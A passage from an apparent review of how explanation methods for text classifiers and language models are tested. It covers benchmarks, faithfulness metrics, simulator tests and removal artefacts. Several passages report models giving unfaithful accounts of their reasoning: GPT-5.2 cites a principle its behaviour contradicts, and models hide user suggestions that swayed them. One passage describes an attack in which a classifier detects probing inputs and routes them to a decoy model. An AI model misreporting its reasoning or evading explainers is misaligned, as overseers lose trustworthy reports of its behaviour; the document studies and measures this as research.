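| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

A faithful explanation of BERT should give the effect of service as 1.42, even though 0.98 better describes how people rate restaurants.

The best explainer overall was a simple baseline. To estimate how better food would change the model's output, it finds another real review with the desired combination of opinions and subtracts the model's output on the original review from the model's output on the other review. Only two of the six published methods compared did as well as the baseline on any of the three distance measures.

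However, the baseline received the direction of the change and the predicted labels for every aspect, while four of the six methods received neither. Some of their errors may come from lacking this information. The result still shows that a new method has to beat a very simple one to justify its complexity.

### Texts from a known process

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object in *LIBERTy* to using human edits as the reference. People and language models tend to make similar small changes when they edit a short text to fit a new label, so an explainer that asks a language model to rewrite the text could score well because its edits resemble the human ones. The concern is reasonable, but the response of the model being explained to a human edit is still a real effect of that edit.

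LIBERTy replaces the editors with a fully specified process:

1. The researchers draw up a graph of at least eight concepts, with an equation that sets each concept's value from the concepts that influence it and some random noise.
2. They draw a value for every concept and give these values to GPT-4o, along with a persona and a template based on real texts. GPT-4o writes the text with its randomness turned off.
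3. To make the second text of a pair, they change one concept and recalculate the concepts that depend on it. GPT-4o then writes the text again from the new values, with the same persona and template.

The three datasets contain interviews with nurses for predicting workplace violence, forum posts about symptoms for detecting diseases, and personal statements for rating job applicants. The texts average more than 300 words. The five target models are DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model, which the researchers trained on these tasks, and Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which they only prompted.

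In LIBERTy, the tester knows the process that generates the texts but not the target model's rule, and the two can differ considerably. In the nurse interviews, for example, changing the nurse's age shifts the true outcome by 1.154 on the benchmark's scale but GPT-4o's prediction by only 0.300.

Recalculating dependent concepts also changes what a concept effect means. In the applicant data, gender influences the rating only through concepts such as education and work experience. If the tester changes the gender, the education in the new text may change too. A model that uses education but not gender would then show an effect of gender. Similarly, if a better taste also led reviewers to describe a better smell, changing the taste would change the output of $m_S$, which doesn't use taste. A nonzero effect in LIBERTy therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the concept directly.

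### Error distance and order-faithfulness

One of LIBERTy's two scores for explanations is the error distance, which compares a concept's measured effect on the model's output with the effect the explainer gives. The model outputs a probability for each class, so each effect is a list of changes, one per class. The error distance averages three distances between the two lists, which capture differences in direction, in size and in both together. A perfect score is 0.

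Order-faithfulness asks whether the explainer ranks concept changes correctly. For changes 1 and 2, let $E_{1k}$ and $E_{2k}$ be their measured effects on class $k$, and $M_{1k}$ and $M_{2k}$ the explainer's estimates. With $K$ classes, the score is the share of classes on which the two agree about which effect is larger:

$$\mathrm{OF}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\bigl[\operatorname{sign}(E_{1k}-E_{2k})=\operatorname{sign}(M_{1k}-M_{2k})\bigr]$$

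The benchmark averages this over pairs of changes and over texts. A perfect explainer scores 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

The beer review shows why both measures are useful. Suppose an explainer for $m_O$ does not account for the clipping and reports effects of 1.2 for taste, −1.2 for smell and −2 for appearance. It ranks the three changes correctly, so its order-faithfulness is perfect, but its estimate for taste is wrong by 1.2.

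Averaged over the datasets and models, the main results were:

| How the explainer estimates the effect | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a similar text, using a network trained on the task (FT Match) | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Finds a text with similar predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Finds a text with the same predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Finds a similar text, using general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
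| Has a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erases the concept from the model's internal representation (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

FT Match did best, but it was more accurate when the target model was DeBERTa (error distance 0.16) than when it was GPT-4o (0.48). Like FT Match, DeBERTa is a network trained on the task, so the two probably measure similarity in much the same way.

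Rewriting had beaten matching on CEBaB but ranked concept changes no better than chance here. Toker and colleagues conclude that its earlier success came from imitating human editors. Rewriting may also have done worse here because the rewriting model has to estimate how a change in one concept affects the others, while matching uses texts that the known process produced.

### Testing reasons given in sentences

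A sentence that gives a reason for an answer usually implies that certain concepts affected it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) scores language models' explanations by comparing each concept's measured effect on the answer with how often the explanations mention it. Faithful explanations should often mention concepts with large effects and rarely mention those with negligible effects.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model's explanation failing to match its behavior. GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although the principle it had cited implied that it would continue straight again.

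A tester can also give the model preferences to report. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each person's preferences were random weights between −100 and 100 on five attributes, such as ceiling height. The weights never appeared in the training data.

The researchers then used GPT-4o's new choices to estimate the weights it was applying, and separately asked it to state them. The stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.54. The correlation was only 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, which had not seen the choices, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. Training on correct reports for half of the people raised the correlation to 0.74 for the other half.

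This design avoids a problem with planted rules because it checks reports against the behaviour the model learned rather than the behaviour the researchers intended. But the estimates use only 50 choices per person, so noise may have lowered the correlations. The reports are also lists of numbers, which are much easier to score than ordinary sentences.

*Did the Model Use That?* tested eleven frontier models on a simpler kind of report, whether a user's suggestion influenced the answer. Their balanced accuracies were 0.50 to 0.66. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to suggestions that had an influence and those that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Most models failed to disclose suggestions that had influenced them. Training raised the balanced accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.49 to 0.86.

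### Testing the measures of faithfulness

Researchers often use automatic measures to score sentence explanations, but these measures also need testing. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, test them on pairs of edited models that give the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they give one copy of a model the false information that she is a researcher and another copy the false information that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no, but an explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful only to the first copy.

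A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score. The share of pairs in which it does so is its diagnosticity, and choosing at random gives 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava used two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and reasoning in several steps. That makes eight results for each measure:

| Measure | What it checks | Results above 0.5 | Range |
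|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the reasoning leaves the answer the same | 8 of 8 | 0.51–0.61 |
| CC-SHAP, for reasoning before the answer | The same input words matter for the reasoning and the answer | 6 of 8 | 0.32–0.94 |
| CC-SHAP, for explanations after the answer | The same input words matter for the explanation and the answer | 5 of 8 | 0.35–0.90 |
| Adding mistakes | Errors in the reasoning change the answer | 4 of 8 | 0.41–0.60 |
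| Filler tokens | Replacing the reasoning with dots changes the answer | 4 of 8 | 0.27–0.82 |
| Early answering | Cutting the reasoning short changes the answer | 2 of 8 | 0.29–0.75 |
| Simulatability | The explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0 of 8 | 0.01–0.08 |
| Counterfactual edits | The explanation mentions an added word that changed the answer | 0 of 8 | 0 |

Paraphrasing was significantly better than chance in five of the eight cases, more than any other measure, but its best score was only 0.61. No measure was significantly better than chance on the task with several reasoning steps.

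The scores near zero mostly reflect ties rather than measures ranking the wrong explanation higher. Simulatability and counterfactual edits give coarse scores, so the two explanations in a pair often tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava converted four of the other measures to yes-or-no scores, the results for those measures also fell sharply.

The answer key is also only as reliable as the edits. The researchers checked the edits by testing whether each edited model predicted the supposedly faithful explanation better than the other one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but did so for less than half of the analogy pairs. The highest score in the table, 0.94, comes from the analogy task, so it is weak evidence for CC-SHAP.

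Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, obtained known answers without editing models by designing tasks in which the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have carried out. They labelled 3,066 chains of reasoning from ten models. Most measures again performed close to chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.70 on whole chains, meaning it ranked a random faithful chain above a random unfaithful one 70% of the time.

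Testing is also difficult because an explanation can be accurate but incomplete. Some tests plant a hint in the prompt and count the model's reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such reasoning may simply have left something out. Many of the flagged chains counted as faithful under other measures, including more than half of them for some models. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning is sensible, but such measures do poorly when tested on known answers, so their results don't prove that the chains were faithful.

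### When the simulator ignores the explanation

Simulatability tests often use a language model, called a simulator, instead of people to predict the target model's output from explanations. This is cheaper, but a simulator may be able to predict the output without the explanation.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this on text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. Their simulators could see examples of a classifier's predictions, with explanations given as concepts, word weights or sentences, and then predicted the classifier's labels for new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of these texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5.

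With only the task description and the class names, the simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if they matched all of its correct predictions. They had seen none of its predictions, so they apparently made the same errors independently. Adding explanations usually changed the scores only slightly.

Explanations of different quality sometimes received the same score. For a classifier that distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another listed academic words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against that class. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

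Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" makes the simulator learn what the labels mean, but Poché and colleagues show that it also creates a different shortcut. They added a dummy explainer that only names the class, for example by linking "Class_0" with "surgeon". It beat every real concept method, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier decides.

The simulators may still have made some use of the explanations. The gains were clearer on a difficult emotion dataset, where the simulators could rely less on prior knowledge. The largest simulator had about 15 billion parameters, and none used extended reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

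Mayne and colleagues guard against prior knowledge by measuring how much an explanation improves a simulator's accuracy. If $A_0$ is the accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, their score is

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides. For 18 language models explaining their own answers, it ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information specific to that model. But prediction accuracy rose by only 4 to 11 percentage points, and 5–15% of the explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction.

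Another safeguard is to change the target model so that prior knowledge no longer helps. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of a classifier trained on COMPAS, a well-known dataset about criminal reoffending. A language model that explained the classifier without any access to it scored 0.78, where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers retrained the classifier without the number of prior crimes, its most important feature, the score fell to 0.54.

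Kim and colleagues also propose a system, FAX, that checks sentences before users see them. It splits a draft explanation into separate claims, edits the input to test the uncertain ones, runs the target model on the edited input, and removes or rewrites claims that fail. On programs trained to play a computer game, predictions based on its explanations were correct 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best alternative.

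Clipping could also make this check give the wrong result. For the beer review, it is true that $m_O$ takes the taste into account, but changing the taste from "bad" to "good" leaves the output at 1, so the claim would appear false. Changing "bad" to "horrible" would change the output and support the claim. FAX allows up to three tests per claim, so it could reach the right answer if the tests included both edits.

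## How far do results on hand-designed classifiers carry over to language models?

Tests on trained language models take more work than tests on hand-designed classifiers, and the correct explanations are less certain. The simpler tests can replace them only if an explainer behaves similarly on both.

In 2020, Camburu and colleagues argued that results on hand-designed classifiers probably do carry over, because trained networks sometimes rely on simple combinations of words too. Their 2019 paper gives the example of networks trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These networks may rely heavily on single-word rules as simple as one line of the keyword model, such as treating "outdoors" as a sign that the sentence follows and "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction.

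But in the same 2019 paper, Camburu and colleagues warned that very simple models "may not be representative" of the large networks used in practice. Both positions can be true, because a network may use a one-word rule for some sentence pairs and something far more complicated for others. The tester usually doesn't know which pairs get the one-word rule.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found behaviour in a language model that resembles an ordered list of rules. GPT-5-mini answered survey questions as respondents described by lists of attributes. The researchers ranked the attributes by Shapley value and withheld the leading ones in turn. When the top attribute was withheld, the second-ranked one became the leading predictor for 13 of 15 outcomes. The paper compares this to a judge who consults cues in a fixed order. The keyword model similarly falls back on "nice" when "very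 good" is missing.

However, a weighted sum would produce the same pattern, because removing its largest term makes the second largest term the largest. In the keyword model, by contrast, "nice" has no effect while "very good" is present. Evidence for an ordered rule would have to show that the second attribute has little effect until the first is removed.

### What failures and successes show

A failure on a small model proves that the explainer can fail. Whether it will fail in the same way on a language model depends on what caused the failure.

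Some failures come entirely from the explanation method. LIME, for example, cannot detect the effect of words missing from the text, however large the target model is.

Other failures depend on the target model's rule. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no features from seven up, some rules give an irrelevant feature a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. The failure is therefore not limited to tiny models, but the proof doesn't show how common it is.

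With $n$ features there are $2^{2^n}$ possible rules, and the paper proves that at least $2^{2^{n-1}}-n-3$ of them give some irrelevant feature a nonzero Shapley value. For seven features, this lower bound is about $5\times10^{-20}$ of all rules. The true share may be far higher, since it is over 99% for four features, but we can infer almost nothing about a particular language model from the bound alone.

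A method's success on a hand-designed classifier carries over to language models less reliably than a failure does. For example, gradient times input found all the planted single-token shortcuts in an LSTM but fewer than half of them in BERT.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (*Explanation Bias is a Product*, 2025) compared six explainers on artificial and natural text. They trained BERT and a newer relative, ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. Since no position carried any information, an unbiased explainer should rank each position first about equally often. For the natural text, they joined three sentences that all described causes, or three that didn't, in all six orders. Here, too, each sentence position should rank first equally often.

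Some findings held in both settings. Explanations of BERT tended to favour later positions, and the explainer that differed most from the others was usually the most biased. But the ranking of explainers changed. On artificial text, Integrated Gradients had the lowest or joint lowest position bias for BERT, at 0.11 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 to 0.53 for the plain gradient. On passages about causes, Integrated Gradients was the most biased explainer of BERT.

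A tester who chose Integrated Gradients because of the results on artificial data would have chosen badly. However, the two settings differ in several ways. The networks could learn nothing from the random labels in the artificial data but classified the natural text almost perfectly, and Kamp and colleagues measured positions in tokens in one setting and in sentences in the other.

### Would the removal artefacts survive?

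The designer of a beer model decides how it responds to a hidden word. Rule 4 makes the word neutral, and rule 3 keeps its place in the sentence. A language model learns its response to a hidden word, so hiding words could produce different artefacts.

At least one artefact must carry over to language models. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing.", the taste model has a false sufficient subset made up of "Tastes" and the second "amazing". If the tester deletes every other word and the punctuation, the remaining text is "Tastes amazing". The genuine subset, "Tastes" and the first "amazing", leaves the same text. Therefore, for any model that gives identical texts identical scores, either both subsets pass the test or neither does. If the tester replaces the other words with placeholders instead, the two texts differ, and a language model might score them differently.

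The artefact in "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" also depends on the removal method. Deleting "Tastes" leaves "horrible, peculiar smell", which most readers would take to mean that the smell is horrible. A model that understands English well would probably read it the same way, so better language skills would not remove this artefact. But if a placeholder replaces "Tastes", a language model may guess that the missing word refers to an aspect other than smell.

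Suppose that whenever "Tastes" is hidden, the score moves a fraction $p$ of the way from the correct reading to the one in which "horrible" describes the smell. If the model otherwise follows the rules of $m_S$, the Shapley values are

$$w_{\text{Tastes}}\approx0.258\,p,\qquad w_{\text{peculiar}}=-0.15+0.025\,p.$$

"Tastes" ranks above "peculiar" when $p$ is greater than about 0.53. A tester could estimate $p$ for a real language model by scoring a few such sentences with and without the aspect word.

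### Language models add artefacts of their own

Unfamiliar placeholders can also disturb a language model in ways that rule 4 excludes. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested explanations of seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explainer ranked highest and removed the rest. The win rate is how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping a random 20% of tokens.

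For GPT-2 on short film reviews, attention weights had a win rate of 60% when the researchers deleted the other tokens, but only 13% when they replaced those tokens with unknown-word or padding tokens. The explanations were the same in both cases, so the drop must come from how GPT-2 responds to the replacement tokens. However, GPT-2 is a poor test case because it classified only 52% to 74% of the reviews correctly, depending on the prompt.

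The removal method also mattered for newer models. When Llama 3.2 classified how two sentences were related, the win rate for attention weights was 86% if words were deleted and 43% if they were replaced with random words from other texts. For Qwen 2.5, it was about 77% with either method. Switching methods changed whether attention passed the 55% threshold in five of the 28 combinations of model and task.

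Training on masked text may not solve the problem. Sridhar and colleagues replaced words in medical exam questions with a made-up placeholder and measured how far this shifted the distribution of Llama 3.1's answers. After retraining on such texts, the shift was still 0.17 and 0.15 on two sets of questions (0 means no shift), compared with at most 0.03 on their image and table datasets. Hase and colleagues point out that a model trained on masked inputs is a different model, so explanations of it may not apply to the original.

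*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) claims instead that a mask token removes a word's meaning without creating artefacts. Its example masks "green" in "He is a green hand". But a "green hand" is a beginner, so hiding "green" can also change the meaning of "hand", even if the placeholder is perfectly neutral.

Some inputs may be less sensitive to the removal method. *Answering the persona, not the person* tested two methods on GPT-5-mini. Deleting the three leading attributes changed 52.9% of its answers, and marking them as not recorded changed 54.3%. Repeating identical calls changed about 29.5%. The two methods changed similar shares of answers, though possibly not the same answers. Deletion also disrupts an attribute list less than a sentence, because the list's entries don't depend on each other grammatically.

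In principle, a model can behave in any way on shortened texts, regardless of how it behaves on complete ones. Ju and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this. The attackers train a classifier to detect altered inputs, which are then sent to a separate model. An explainer that works by removing words therefore describes the separate model, which is not used for predictions on real text.

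### Changing the known answers

*Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, Serrano's 2024 doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, tested how much the choice of test set matters when the relevant words are known. Its third project compared two explainers, the size of the gradient and gradient times input, on Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo. These models have about 7 billion parameters each and were already old by late 2026.

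The tests covered three kinds of text:

- **Artificial grammar:** sentences such as "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", where "A" and "niece" determine the singular verb.
- **Model-written grammar:** more natural sentences with a similar structure, which each model wrote itself and found much easier to predict.
- **Fiction:** model-written sentences that name a book and its main character. To produce the right name, the model must have used some of the title.

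Serrano measured how much of each explainer's ranking a user would have to read before reaching a relevant token. Lower is better:

| Model | Ranking | Artificial grammar | Model-written grammar | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Gradient size | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 | Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 | Random | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Mistral | Gradient size | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
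| Mistral | Gradient times input | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Mistral | Random | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| OLMo | Gradient size | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| OLMo | Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| OLMo | Random | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

For Llama 2 and Mistral, gradient size was the better of the two explainers on both grammar tests. Serrano correctly concludes that using unnatural sentences didn't change the recommendation, though the advantage of gradient size almost disappeared for Llama 2. The recommendation did change on fiction, where neither explainer beat a random ranking for these two models. For OLMo, neither explainer was convincing on any test.

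The fiction sentences were longer, but splitting them into shorter and longer halves didn't reproduce the grammar results. In the grammar tests, the explainers had to show why the model preferred one verb form to the other, such as "hasn't" to "haven't". In the fiction test, they had to show why it predicted the character's name, without comparing the name to an alternative. This difference may partly account for the change in results. One of the fiction sets also had only 38 sentences.

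Serrano recommends test sets whose known answers resemble what users will later want explained. If the best explainer for one language model can differ between grammar and fiction, a ranking of explainers on five-rule beer models is weak evidence about which one to use on a language model.

### Do tests on the language model itself avoid the problem?

Testing explanation methods directly on the language model avoids the question of transfer, but the tester then doesn't know for certain what the correct explanation is. Human judgement and deletion tests can be used instead, but they have the weaknesses described earlier.

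Ju and colleagues also criticize consistency tests, in which a tester replaces words with synonyms, checks that the prediction is the same, and blames the explainer if the explanation changes. But the model may have switched to different evidence. To show this, Ju and colleagues built a classifier that selects 20% of the words in a film review and uses only those. They replaced 10% of the words in each review and searched for versions with the same prediction but different selected words. For 31.8% of reviews, they found a version that shared no selected words with the original. When they replaced 20% of the words, this rose to 50.5%. Because they searched for such cases, the figures don't show how often ordinary rewording has this effect.

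With a hand-designed classifier, the tester can check the rules to see whether the model switched to different evidence.

### From five reviews to an error rate

Camburu and colleagues (2020) apply three beer models to five reviews. These examples show that certain errors are possible, but the paper doesn't measure how often they occur.

A small extension shows why this matters. Take the template "Tastes A, B smell" and put each of the six sentiment words in both places, which gives 36 reviews. Under $m_S$, only the opinion of the smell should count. The rules give these results when aspect words can be hidden:

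| Error | Shapley values | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| "Tastes" gets some weight | 36 of 36 | 23 of 36 |
| "Tastes" gets more weight than the smell opinion | 7 of 36 | 7 of 36 |
| The taste opinion gets more weight than the smell opinion | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Weights are compared by absolute value. The two reviews in the last row are the ones Camburu and colleagues chose for $m_S$, which describe the taste as "horrible" or "amazing" and the smell as "peculiar". The examples are real failures, but a reader could easily overestimate how common such failures are.

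A larger test could follow the design of *Explainability is NOT a Game*, which covers every rule on four yes-or-no features except the two that always give the same output. That makes 65,534 rules with 16 possible inputs each, or 1,048,544 cases. For 61.7% of the rules, an irrelevant feature has a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, ignoring signs, on at least one input. But this happens in only 10.0% of all cases. An irrelevant feature ranks first on at least one input for 1.9% of the rules, and in 0.16% of all cases.

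The reported error rate therefore depends heavily on whether a tester counts rules or inputs, and also on which rules the tester includes. This study gives every possible rule equal weight, although few are likely to resemble a sentiment classifier.

A version of the beer test that measures error rates would need:

- **Many rules.** They should include negation, cancelling opinions, limits on the score and words whose absence matters, with a separate error rate for each type.
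- **Generated texts of different lengths.** Basu and Chakraborty found that deletion usually gave higher win rates than replacement on short texts, but that the pattern reversed for most models on long film reviews.
- **Several removal methods.** The tester should compare deletion, placeholders, plausible substitutes and the removal of whole phrases, and report the results separately.
- **An answer key for each type of explanation.** Otherwise, a correct Shapley explainer could lose marks for not finding a minimal sufficient subset.
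- **Published code.** A short program would have exposed the errors in the printed Shapley values for the beer reviews. Camburu and colleagues did release the code for their 2019 test on trained networks.

The tester could measure transfer directly by training a language model to follow the same rules, checking that it does so on complete reviews, and running the same explainers on it. If the explainers that make the most errors on the hand-designed classifiers also make the most on the language model, testing on hand-designed classifiers has some predictive value. Comparing the two models' scores on shortened reviews would then show how many of the remaining differences come from the language model's learned response to hidden words.
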